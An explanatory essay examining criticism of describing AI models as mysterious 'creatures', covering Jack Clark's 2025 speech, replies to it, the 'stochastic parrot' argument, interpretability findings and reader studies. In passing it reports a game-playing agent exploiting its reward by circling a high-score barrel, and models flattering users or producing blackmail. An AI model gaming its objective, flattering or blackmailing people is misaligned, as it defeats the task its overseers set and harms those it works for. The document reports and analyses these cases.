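# The criticism of describing AI models as mysterious creatures

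## What did Jack Clark say, and what do the critics object to?

AI companies build chatbots and software agents on language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to continue text. Some of their developers describe these models as strange beings, alive or alien or grown, that nobody fully understands. Researchers in AI ethics object to this language as anthropomorphism, which means describing something that is not human as if it had human thoughts, feelings or intentions. They also think it benefits the companies by making the products look more capable than they are and drawing attention away from the people who design and sell them.

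A much-quoted example is a speech Jack Clark gave in October 2025. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Judging the speech requires some knowledge of how models are made, because "grown", one of his central words, is partly a literal description of the engineering.

### How a language model is made

Engineers make the first decisions. They choose the training text, typically a large share of the public web along with books and computer code. They choose the architecture, which is the layout of the calculations that turn input text into a prediction. They also choose the training goal, which in the first and longest stage is to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word).

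An automatic procedure does the rest of that stage. A model contains billions of numbers, its weights, which start out random. The procedure runs a passage of text through the model, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software then computes a penalty: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Suppose the passage is "The capital of France is" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.2. The penalty is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. At a probability of 0.5 it would be about 0.69. Calculus shows, for each weight, which direction of change would lower the penalty, and the procedure moves every weight a little that way:

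new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the penalty for that weight)

The procedure repeats this over trillions of tokens, and at no point does an engineer write a weight by hand.

In a later stage of training, people write or rate sample answers, and the procedure adjusts the weights again to make the preferred kind of answer more probable. The linguist Emily Bender, one of the main critics of creature language, described this stage in the podcast episode *Wrapping Up a Hellish 2025* (Bender and Hanna, 2025). She said that the output is still a likely next token, but that a great deal of exploited human labour has shifted the probabilities. Her tone differs from the companies', but she and they mostly agree on the basic mechanics.

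A language model's weights are hard to read because they are huge tables of unlabelled numbers. In ordinary software, by contrast, a video-game character speaks a line because a programmer put it there, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points out in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). Anthropic's researchers found a few neurons, the small units of calculation inside a model, that each matched a recognisable concept. Most responded to a mix of unrelated concepts, because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons.

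Interpretability, the research into how weights produce behaviour, has made progress on this problem. The company used a technique from signal processing to identify more than 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, though Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more. By the time of his essay, researchers could also follow some short chains of computation. When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the internal pattern for "Dallas" triggers the one for "Texas", which together with "capital" triggers "Austin".

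"Grown" is literally true in that people set the conditions and a detailed structure emerges that nobody designed, but it is otherwise a metaphor. A plant feeds itself and follows its own genes, whereas a model's weights change only while somebody runs a training procedure on them, towards a goal that somebody chose. Being "grown" also doesn't make a model a creature. Amodei's list of other systems that people understand in principle but not in detail includes snowflakes and economies.

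### The speech at The Curve

Clark is a former technology journalist who worked at OpenAI before Anthropic. He was Anthropic's head of policy when he gave the speech at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, California. He published the text on 13 October 2025 in his newsletter, Import AI.

In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) recalls seeing shapes in his dark bedroom as a child and thinking they were creatures that meant him harm. When he turned on the light, he saw a pile of clothes on a chair, a bookshelf and a lampshade. He compares humanity in 2025 to that child, except that the light now reveals real creatures, which are current and future AI systems. He says people are dealing with "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He complains that some people are spending heavily to persuade the public that AI is just a tool, and warns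 that anyone who doesn't believe in the creature is "guaranteed to lose".

That contrast leaves out the obvious possibility of a complicated and unpredictable machine, which fits much of Clark's evidence just as well. His oldest example dates from 2016, when he and Amodei, both then at OpenAI, wrote about a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game. The researchers had rewarded it for scoring points. Its boat never finished the race but kept circling to run over the same high-score barrel, hitting walls and setting itself on fire in the process. Clark sees no fundamental difference between that boat and a language model trained on a muddled measure of helpfulness. He may be right, but the boat is not a creature, and the fault lay in the goal people had chosen for it.

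His newer evidence is situational awareness, meaning signs in a model's output that it registers what it is and what is happening to it, for example that it is an AI being tested. Clark says the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released the month before, showed a jump in these signs. A system card is the document of test results that a developer publishes with a model. Clark's wording quickly gets stronger. He writes that the tool "seems" at times to act as though it knew it was a tool, and two sentences later he writes "I am sure it is coming to life".

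Clark then imagines a hammer factory where a hammer comes off the line and says, "I am a hammer, how interesting!" The analogy is vivid but rather poor. Unlike a hammer, a language model is trained on text that includes a lot of writing about AI, and developers commonly train chatbots to identify themselves as AI. A model that calls itself a model is therefore much less surprising than a talking hammer, and tests of situational awareness have to look for more than that kind of statement.

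Clark placed a note above the published text, which critics who know only the creature passage can miss. Someone at the conference had asked whether his case depends on AI systems being self-aware or sentient, and Clark answers that this is "not load-bearing at all". Situational awareness matters to him as a symptom of something complex inside the system that nobody can fully explain or predict, and his policy ideas are the same whether the behaviour is role-play or real self-awareness. Proof that models feel nothing would therefore not refute his argument. But it would not excuse phrases like "coming to life" either, because an argument that doesn't depend on sentience doesn't need them.

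Clark ends by saying that labour groups, social groups and religious leaders should have a say, and he urges the public to make demands of companies like his. To people anxious about jobs he says, "Force us to share economic data." He tells those worried about mental health and child safety to force companies to monitor for harm on their platforms and share what they find. He tells those who fear misaligned systems, which pursue goals their makers did not intend, to force companies to publish details. He is calling for transparency, which means that developers disclose their data, tests and design decisions. Clark adds that he feels a lot of responsibility for his own part and his company's.

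Clark's chief executive, Amodei, uses similar language. In the 2025 essay he compares training to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, and credits his co-founder Chris Olah with saying that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei again says training is more like growing than building, and uses this to explain why models have behaved in ways their makers did not want, from flattery to blackmail.

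### The replies to Clark

The loudest reply came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the Trump administration's adviser on AI. He accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering" (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Regulatory capture means bending an industry's rules to one company's advantage. Sacks's post, on 14 October, quoted the one in which Clark had shared the essay (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

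Sacks had a stake in the matter because he opposed state AI laws, which he thought would create a "patchwork" and slow the United States in a race with China. Anthropic had fought a proposed ten-year ban on such laws and was the only major AI lab to support California's SB 53, which requires more transparency from leading developers. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

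Sacks and the ethics researchers both suspect that AI companies benefit from frightening talk about AI. But he wanted fewer rules on the companies, while the researchers want them held accountable for more. His accusation concerns Anthropic's motives and gives no reason to think Clark described the models wrongly. SB 53 places duties on Anthropic itself, which makes even the claim about motive harder to support. Large companies sometimes welcome rules that smaller rivals can less easily afford to follow, but Nolan describes SB 53 as aimed at the leading labs.

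Other replies came from journalists and newsletter writers. Romero (2025), in *On the Psychology of AI People*, took the speech as evidence of how people in the industry think, and wrote in his subtitle that they see "mysterious creatures" where others see a financial bubble. The trade publication The Stack called the essay "rambling" and mentioned that Clark had studied English literature. Ingram (2025) was milder. He answered the question in his title, *Should we be afraid of AI?*, with "maybe a little", and noted that Clark reached no firm conclusion about imminent danger. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI safety, praised a "sincere, excellent speech" in his newsletter (*AI #138 Part 2*).

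### What the ethics researchers say about such language

The best-known critics of creature language are a small and closely connected group.

- Emily Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington.
- Alex Hanna, a sociologist, is director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute and wrote the book *The AI Con* with Bender.
- Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, founded that institute after leaving Google, where she had been a technical co-lead of the ethical AI team.
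- Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, was one of Bender and Gebru's co-authors on the 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots".
- Abeba Birhane is a cognitive scientist who studies the data that companies use for training.

No reply to Clark's essay from any of the five has been found. The most likely place for one was Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the podcast on which Bender and Hanna criticize examples of hype, meaning promotion that claims more for a technology than the evidence supports. In April 2025 they had put a prediction by Clark about human-level AI on their list of targets. Two weeks after he published the essay, they devoted an episode, *Drag It All To Hell* (2025), to short news items. The show notes list 29 items, and Clark's essay is not among them.

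These critics have attacked the same kind of language elsewhere. In December 2025 Bender and Hanna went through a TIME article that honoured the "architects of AI". The magazine had written that AI can "scheme, deceive, or blackmail", that it had flooded social media with misinformation, and that AI systems might outcompete humans like an advanced species about to colonise the earth. Bender objected that "the agency of the companies is being hidden". She said that people flood social media, using machines that companies set up and pay for. Hanna said the species comparison treats the systems as working independently, "as if they're not controlled by companies". She also used the word "mystification", which in this debate means presenting a product as more unknowable than it is, so that its makers' choices are hidden.

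Bender had a different complaint about the scheming and blackmail. She said anyone who plays interactive fiction with a chatbot can get it to produce text that looks like either one. She was disputing what the model can do, whereas her remark about hidden agency concerned who was doing it.

Comparing AI to a species is close to Clark's calling it a creature, so Hanna's objection applies fairly well to him too. The criticism about hiding the companies applies less well, because TIME made "AI" the subject of its sentences, while Clark says "we are growing" these systems and tells the public to force "us" to disclose.

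Gebru's criticism is about money. In a Guardian column of 14 May 2026, excerpted in Tafani's *when you talk about these systems as conscious, you're actually doing marketing*, she argues that the companies building these systems are the ones pushing the idea of consciousness or superintelligence. She names Anthropic, which in her words "brands itself as a benevolent AI 'safety' company". Clark answers the part about consciousness in his note on sentience, but he does not answer the part about superintelligence, because in his speech he does promise enormous capability and says that the leading labs had spent tens of billions of dollars that year in expectation of it.

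The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang also criticized Anthropic in The Atlantic in June 2026. Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism* (2026) quotes a passage in which he wrote that Anthropic has the reputation of a giant, but "perhaps what it really excels in is anthropomorphism". His example was the long document that Anthropic calls Claude's "constitution".

### The two charges

Two separate claims run through this criticism.

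Critics object that describing language models as creatures leads people to credit them with abilities, understanding or an inner life beyond what the evidence supports. Testing this claim means finding out what the models can do and whether this description changes what people believe about them.

**Deflected responsibility.** Creature language makes the model look responsible for its own behaviour, so people neither notice nor blame the company's decisions about data, training goals, testing and release. Checking this objection means finding out who made which decisions, and whether people who use or hear this language hold the companies less accountable.

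Either claim could be true without the other. If a model really did blackmail someone, a report could describe its abilities accurately and still leave out the company that trained and released it. A company could also exaggerate its model's abilities while accepting full legal liability for what the model does.

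## What does "stochastic parrot" mean, and has it held up?

The critics' best-known reply to creature language is also an animal comparison, the "stochastic parrot" of Bender and Gebru's 2021 paper. "Stochastic" means involving chance, and a parrot says words without knowing what they mean. This comparison most directly supports the charge that companies exaggerate what their models can do, since a program that only recombines words doesn't understand them. The phrase rests on an argument Bender published in 2020 with Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University.

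### The argument about form and meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, separate the form of language from its meaning. Form is whatever one can observe: marks on a page, bytes in a file, movements of the mouth or hands. Meaning is a relation between those forms and something outside language. They write it as a set of pairs:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions in a language, and I is the set of communicative intents, the things people use expressions to get across. Each pair (e, i) joins an expression to an intent it can evoke, and understanding means working out i from e. When someone says "Open the window!", the listener starts from the standing meaning of the words, which is the same for every speaker, then uses the situation and guesses about the speaker to work out which window they mean and why they want it open.

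Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings of text. Its training data therefore contain expressions, but no intents and no links from words to objects. They argue that such a system cannot learn meaning, however much text it is trained on, because nobody can work out pairs of expressions and intents from the expressions alone.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is good at statistics, and in time it can predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", which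 B used to send in reply to similar messages. A accepts this only because she supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has nothing useful to send, because it has never connected "stick" or "bear" with anything. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear question.

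Any leading chatbot in 2026 will give sensible advice about the bear. This doesn't refute the argument by itself, because the web contains plenty of advice on bears, while the octopus had only two people's chat to learn from. But Bender and Koller predicted that a system with only form to learn from would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", and the bear example is no longer sensitive enough.

The argument also covers less of a modern chatbot than it did of GPT-2. Bender and Koller exempted systems whose training includes more than form. They accepted, for instance, that a model might partly learn the meaning of the programming language Java from code that includes tests pairing inputs with correct outputs, if its developers had equipped it to interpret those tests. Developers now train models on human ratings, captioned pictures and whether the code the models write runs correctly. The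 2020 argument, if sound, therefore applies to the first stage of training but not to the finished product.

### The passage that introduced the phrase

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, applied this argument to the much larger models that companies were then building. They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities about how the forms combine "but without any reference to meaning". They write that text from such a model is not grounded in communicative intent, in "any model of the world" or in any model of the reader's state of mind.

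The same passage is just as much about readers. People make sense of each other's words, even a stranger's, by guessing at the speaker's beliefs and purposes. They do the same with machine output, so it seems coherent whether or not anyone meant anything by it. The paper gives the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his Arabic post, "good morning", into Hebrew as "attack them".

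This claim about readers has held up better than the claim about models. Bender and Koller had already pointed to ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that people grew attached to even when they knew it was a program. If people respond that way to ELIZA, then fluent, personal-sounding output is weak evidence of a mind. This is a direct objection to Clark's talk of a tool "coming to life".

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also connects the danger to responsibility. It warns that synthetic text can enter conversations "without any person or entity being accountable for it". A footnote discusses systems that steer a model's output towards a style or topic, and distinguishes such steering from real communicative intent by whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of the output. That depends on what the organisation accepts responsibility for, whether or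 not anyone can interpret the weights. The complaint would therefore still apply if models were proven to understand every word.

Most of the paper is about other subjects: the energy and money used in training, poorly documented web data that over-represents privileged groups, and the biases that models pick up from that data. Google forced Gebru out in December 2020 in a dispute over the paper, though the company said she had resigned. It fired Mitchell two months later. Bender's page *Stochastic Parrots* lists press coverage of both events.

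### Bender's clarifications

Bender still makes the argument. In her February 2026 lecture slides, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, she presents the octopus much as before and concludes that a learner with access only to form learns only patterns in form. She also corrected several readings of "stochastic parrot" in May and June 2026, in a post of "frequently unasked questions" and an interview with the magazine IEEE Spectrum.

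She said that she and her co-authors never applied the phrase to "AI" as a whole. This fits her view in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Companies and researchers use the term for programs that predict protein shapes, play chess or match photographs of faces. None of these is a language model, so a success in protein research is not evidence against her argument.

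She also pointed out that "stochastic" allows for new output. By choosing a likely next word at each step, a program trained on "the cat sat" and "the dog sat down" can produce "the cat sat down", which appears nowhere in its data. She did not claim that chatbots can't write original sentences, so showing that one did doesn't refute her.

Her largest concession, closely paraphrased, is that models trained on both images and text may meet the 2020 definition of understanding in a very thin way, because they link words to pictures, which are not language. The link is thin because matching "dog" to a region of a photograph falls far short of grasping what a speaker wants. But the concession applies to many leading chatbots, since they now process images.

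Bender said the phrase "stochastic parrot" is a description, not an empirical hypothesis. That fits poorly with the earlier papers, which used experiments to support it. The 2021 paper cites tests as showing that "no actual language understanding is taking place". In one such test, described by Bender and Koller, Google's language model BERT did very well at judging arguments until researchers added copies of the examples with one piece negated. Telltale words then appeared equally often with right and wrong answers, and BERT's score fell to chance. Experiments that can support the description could also weaken it if they came out differently.

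### Looking inside the models

Researchers have looked inside models for structure that the phrase seems to rule out. They usually use a probe, a small separate program trained to read one kind of fact from a model's internal activity.

Othello-GPT is a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Yet according to *From Tokens to States* (2026), probes can read the state of the whole board from the model's activity with more than 99% accuracy. The paper also cites work that found geographical positions and dates inside Llama-2, a general-purpose model from Meta.

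*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a probe can find information the model never uses. But when Kenneth Li and colleagues, who built Othello-GPT, altered its internal activity to encode a different board, its predicted moves changed to suit that board. The model's output therefore depended on the representation. This evidence is limited because it comes from a small world, with 64 squares and a handful of rules.

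Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025) applied the same kind of test to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Jack Lindsey and colleagues built a substitute for parts of the model from units that are easier to interpret. They traced which units influenced which others on a given prompt, then checked their findings by altering the corresponding activity in the real model. For the Dallas example in Amodei's essay, they replaced the pattern for "Texas" with the one for "California", and the model produced "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

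In another test, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The pattern for "rabbit" became active before the second line began, and the line ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that pattern, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". This is hard to reconcile with "haphazardly", because something in the model was already shaping the line towards its last word. The test is weak evidence about meaning, though, because rhyme is a matter of sound and so of form. The Dallas result is better evidence, because the output depended on an internal link between a city, its state and that state's capital.

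Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The substitute model they used also leaves out part of what the real model computes. They were also studying their own employer's product.

A newer paper, *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (September 2026), tests behaviour instead of internal activity. The researchers gave five models tasks resembling invented languages, with rules that the models should not have met in training. They interpret the results as evidence that the models abstract through meaning. In pilot tests, ChatGPT seemed to recall a fragment of one rule weeks later. The researchers think it very unlikely that their rules reached the tested models, but they cannot rule it out. Correct answers also don't show how a model arrived at them, so the interventions on Othello-GPT and Claude are stronger evidence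 here.

*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) contrasts the successful probes with models' failures to track changing situations and to reason through several causal steps. In one study it cites, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a model on taxi routes in New York. The model gave valid directions nearly every time, but the street map implied by its output contained roads that do not exist, and its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers closed a few streets. These failures date from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, but they show that a model can perform well even when its internal map is badly distorted.

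### Does this contradict "any model of the world"?

If a model of the world means internal structure that tracks some part of the world and shapes the output, the link from Dallas to Austin contradicts the claim that the text isn't grounded in "any" model of the world. One working example is enough because the claim says "any". "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that the text cannot have such grounding because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, and because the machine has no ability to share them. That is a reason to deny communicative intent, but it doesn't show that patterns in text could not leave usable information about Texan geography in the weights.

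Defenders of the sentence can accept every experiment and still dispute what it shows. The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, goes through the 2021 passage line by line and notes that it concerns what the text is grounded in, not what the system contains. On his reading, a model holds a picture of how people write about the world, not of the state of the world. Even a chatbot with access to a live train timetable only receives more text. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that the parrot argument depends on the theory that words get their meaning from speakers' intentions and from links to things outside the speaker. On that theory, a map learned from text has no meaning of its own, however accurate it is. Bender and Koller said much the same in 2020, when they denied that a network's internal representations count as meanings.

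This reply is coherent, but if no internal map can count as grounding, readers can no longer learn from the critics' sentence what a model can or cannot do. Someone who takes "not grounded in any model of the world" in the ordinary way will wrongly expect a system that has no usable information about how cities, states and capitals fit together. Even Salvaggio, who is sympathetic, questions the claim about the reader's state of mind, because an industry now adjusts model output to suit an imagined reader.

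### Can a description show that creature language is false?

A description may rule out other claims even if no experiment can overturn it. Someone who knows that a film is a series of still pictures can reject the claim that the figures on the screen are moving, and can explain why they seem to move. The best argument for calling a language model a stochastic parrot works the same way. Developers built a system that computes likely continuations, and readers are known to find intentions in any fluent text. Anyone who says that the system also means something, or is coming to life, needs evidence for that further claim. A lifelike conversation is not enough, because we would expect one if the parrot description were true.

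The best argument against the description is that it fits every language model, so it doesn't distinguish weak models from strong ones. It fitted GPT-2, which gave the useless reply about the bear, and Bender's version of it fits models that now prove theorems and complete some paid freelance jobs. Bender and Koller's paper contains an early sign of this flexibility. They considered programs that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, with no matched sentences. They wrote that if these became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, that would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they then suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding. That may be true, but one could say the same of any task a model masters.

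*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) goes further and argues that the comparison has reached its limits. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps and gain information from their own output, which parrots do not. The paper grants that these models, like parrots, still lack a commitment to truth. It also warns that people may see less need to regulate something they think of as a parrot, which would make it harder for critics to hold the companies to account.

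Calling models stochastic parrots is a good objection to Clark's talk of life, but it does little to answer his warnings about danger. His case for caution doesn't rest on sentience, and a stochastic parrot in Bender's sense could be both powerful and unpredictable. The description can't settle whether he and others overstate that power, because that depends on how the models perform.

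## Does creature language make models look more capable than they are?

Bender and Hanna's book makes the fullest case that creature language makes models look more capable than they are. They wrote it in late 2024 and published it in May 2025, when models were much weaker than they are now.

### The case in *The AI Con*

In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna define hype as inflating the importance of a person, product or technique that you supposedly have to buy or invest in early or miss out. Managers worry that competitors will overtake them, and students worry that classmates with AI skills will get the jobs. All technology hype helps to sell something, but Bender and Hanna think AI hype also connects the product with a popular fantasy about sentient machines. Creature language fits that description well, although the book came out before Clark's speech.

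People who sell AI or invest in it gain when models look more capable than they are. Bender and Hanna cite Microsoft's January 2023 announcement that it intended to invest $10 billion in OpenAI. They also report that venture capitalists put $27.1 billion into AI and machine learning companies in the second quarter of 2024, nearly half of their investments that quarter. Sums like these are a motive to exaggerate, but they don't show that anyone did, since investors would also pay for a technology that worked.

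The book's best evidence is cases in which people relied on a system because of what they had heard it could do. In 2023 the lawyer Steven Schwartz submitted a legal brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, and the court fined him. A professor in Texas pasted his students' essays into ChatGPT, asked whether it had written them, and gave the whole class incomplete grades when it answered yes. Bender and Hanna do approve of some uses of machine learning, such as spell-checkers and software that shows radiologists which parts of a scan need the closest look.

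Bender and Hanna count warnings of catastrophe as hype too. Their book opens at a US Senate forum in late 2023, where Senator Chuck Schumer asked the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to machines killing everyone. The answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna say such numbers come from fantasy rather than data, and that the talk makes the technology's creators look powerful, "if not godlike". In an interview for KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender said that "doomers" and "boosters" agree that AI is real, imminent and inevitable, and disagree only about the outcome.

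This explains why a company might want to frighten people about its product, but it doesn't show that the warning is false. A warning label on a medicine can be accurate even though it also implies that the medicine is strong. Not everyone who gives such warnings profits from them. Hanna told KQED that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario with human extinction as one of its two endings, works at OpenAI. He had actually left the company in 2024 because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly.

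The critics have a better argument in the history of the field. Bender recounts that funders cut back AI research in the United States after a 1966 report and in Britain after a 1973 report. Both reports described great enthusiasm and disappointing results, so a person who assumed in 2024 that AI researchers were overpromising had some precedent.

### Wishful mnemonics

*We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) quotes a 1976 complaint by the computer scientist Drew McDermott about researchers who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND". A researcher who does this assumes what he ought to prove, and McDermott thought the researcher might mislead himself most of all. He called such names "wishful mnemonics", a mnemonic being a label that reminds a programmer what a piece of code is for. He advised the researcher to use the name "G0034" instead, and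 then see whether he could convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

If we replace "creature" with "G0034" in Clark's speech, his evidence still supports the claim that G0034 is hard to predict, but not the claim that it is alive.

The critics' own vocabulary can make models sound less capable than they are. "Parrot" is no more neutral than "creature", and Bender told KQED that she chose the verb in "synthetic text extruding machine" because it's "a little gross".

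In their guide, Bender and Inie advise writers to avoid verbs like "think" and "understand", and others like "asked" and "told", which imply that the system takes part in a conversation. They recommend describing what people use a system to do, and naming the input and output where possible. They would call a model "good for" a purpose rather than "good at" a task, because "good at" suggests that it has skills. By their method, "Claude is good at summarising contracts" might become "Claude is good for turning a long contract into a one-page summary that a lawyer can check."

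The new sentence is more informative because it includes the model's input, its output and who uses the result. But it leaves out how often the summary is right, which a buyer most needs to know. A company could also falsely claim, in plain words, that its model is "good for diagnosing cancer." Plain wording makes some exaggerations easier to notice, but checking a claim still requires measuring how well the model performs.

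### Experiments on readers

Researchers have tested whether wording changes what people believe about these systems. None of the three projects described here used the word "creature" or language as dramatic as Clark's speech, so they provide only indirect evidence about this criticism.

The closest test is in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), by Inie, Druga and colleagues, including Bender. They invented 16 products in eight pairs, such as two systems for legal recommendations, and wrote two short pitches for each product, one with humanlike language and one without it. The 954 participants compared the products in each pair, one pitched with humanlike language and the other without it, assigned at random. Depending on their group, they chose which product they would trust for their own use, which they thought would give users better output, or both.

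The humanlike wording made almost no difference overall. When thinking of their own use, participants chose the humanlike pitch 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times, or 51% to 49%. When asked which would give better output, the question closest to perceived capability, they chose the humanlike pitch 2,529 times and the plain one 2,439 times. Neither result differs reliably from an even split.

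One of the four kinds of humanlike language in the experiment was biological metaphor, such as "neural networks" where the plain pitch had "weighted networks". This is the closest the study comes to testing the effect of calling a model "grown". Across both rounds, people choosing for personal use picked the biological wording 601 times and the plain wording 642 times, so the metaphor didn't make the pitch more appealing.

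The one apparent exception came in the first round, when participants preferred pitches that used mental words such as "know" and "decide" by about 56% to 44% for personal use. Those pitches were for recommendation systems and personal assistants. In the second round, the researchers used the mental words for other products, and the preference disappeared. Recommendation systems and personal assistants still did somewhat better, though they were now described with a different kind of humanlike wording. The type of product may therefore matter more than the words.

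The design has limits. Participants had to pick a product even if they distrusted both, and many explained their choice as the lesser of two evils. A pitch of under 80 words for an imaginary product is also little exposure compared with years of news coverage. Still, the study directly tested the claim that humanlike descriptions raise trust, and it didn't find the effect. Bender and Inie nevertheless wrote in their 2026 guide that anthropomorphizing language "promotes misplaced trust".

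The guide does cite research showing that people associate the term "artificial intelligence" with high competence. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) found the same in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*. They showed each of 397 people one of ten terms and asked for ratings from 1 to 5. Statements such as that the thing "has great capabilities" measured competence, and separate statements, such as that it has intentions, beliefs or free will, measured anthropomorphism. The table gives the average ratings for six of the terms.

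| Term shown | Competence | Anthropomorphism |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | 4.23 | 1.65 |
| Computer program | 4.10 | 1.76 |
| Artificial intelligence | 4.01 | 2.39 |
| Machine learning | 3.69 | 2.09 |
| Decision support system | 3.45 | 2.33 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.44 | 1.93 |

People rated "artificial intelligence" as more competent than "sophisticated statistical model", as the guide says. But they rated "computer" at least as competent, and it had the lowest anthropomorphism rating. People can evidently think a machine is very capable without thinking it has a mind. Even for "artificial intelligence", anthropomorphism ratings were on average below the middle of the scale, so people leaned towards disagreeing that it had a mind.

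Langer and colleagues also asked people how well the system would do 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness, compared with a human. The term used for the system made no significant difference to people's answers. They suggest that the comparison with humans may have led people to think of all machines as one group.

In a second experiment, with 622 people, the terms did affect trust, though not in the way critics of hype would expect. When the system evaluated an employee's phone calls with customers, people trusted "artificial intelligence" least of the six machine terms, at 2.48 out of 7, and "sophisticated statistical model" most, at 3.67. When the system assigned maintenance work, they trusted the statistical model least, at 4.60, compared with 4.94 for AI.

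In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) gave people a quiz about AI and then asked whether AI seemed "like wizardry" or "supernatural", among other things. In a study of 1,000 people, those who knew less found AI more magical and were slightly keener on AI products. People rated AI 0.13 points less magical on a seven-point scale for each extra question they got right.

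Participants' rating of what AI could do, such as writing a news article or piloting a plane, went up by 0.07. So the people who found AI most magical were not, in general, the ones who thought it most capable, and they also feared its effect on humanity more. This weakens the idea that mystery sells AI by making it seem more capable, though it supports the simpler idea that mystery sells AI. Tully and colleagues measured what people already knew and believed, and did not vary how AI was described to them, so the study can't show how creature language affects a reader.

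*Those Who Know Less About AI are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), the three researchers' summary for marketers, suggests that brands selling to less knowledgeable customers focus on the "magic" of AI. It adds that these customers may overestimate what AI can do, and that education is crucial for responsible use. Bender and Inie read the research as an argument against educating the public. That reading is too harsh, but the advice is very close to what the critics accuse the industry of doing.

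### The record of late 2026

Readers who believe what AI developers say about their models' capabilities aren't misled if those claims are true. The critics' argument on this point has weakened considerably since 2025.

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. An operator is a linear rule for moving the points of a space around. The problem is whether every bounded operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some closed part of that space, other than the zero point alone or the whole space, into itself. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such part. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers, as the mathematics blog Matemáticas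 y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026).

Bender and Hanna had listed the promise that AI is on the verge of "doing science for us" among claims that are mostly hype. They were wrong about mathematics. They also wrote that people sell technology as "AI" by suggesting it can do things that "intrinsically require human judgment, perception, or creativity". Most people would have said that finding a counterexample like this one required those things. Someone could reply that the model wasn't creative in the human sense, but then we can no longer use "creativity" to predict which tasks a machine will fail at.

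The proof also avoids an objection that Bender raised in a footnote to her 2026 encyclopedia article. A checked proof is correct however the model arrived at it, and checking it doesn't require understanding the model's weights. Bender called it "quite suspect" when developers say they don't understand where their models' capabilities come from. She argued that claims about capabilities extrapolate from scores on a limited set of test questions, and are unsupported without a theory of how the system gets its answers. Her objection is reasonable when a company reports a high score and concludes that its model can reason.

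Mathematics is unusual in that computers can check the answers. The Remote Labor Index, which is closer to ordinary work, tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models.

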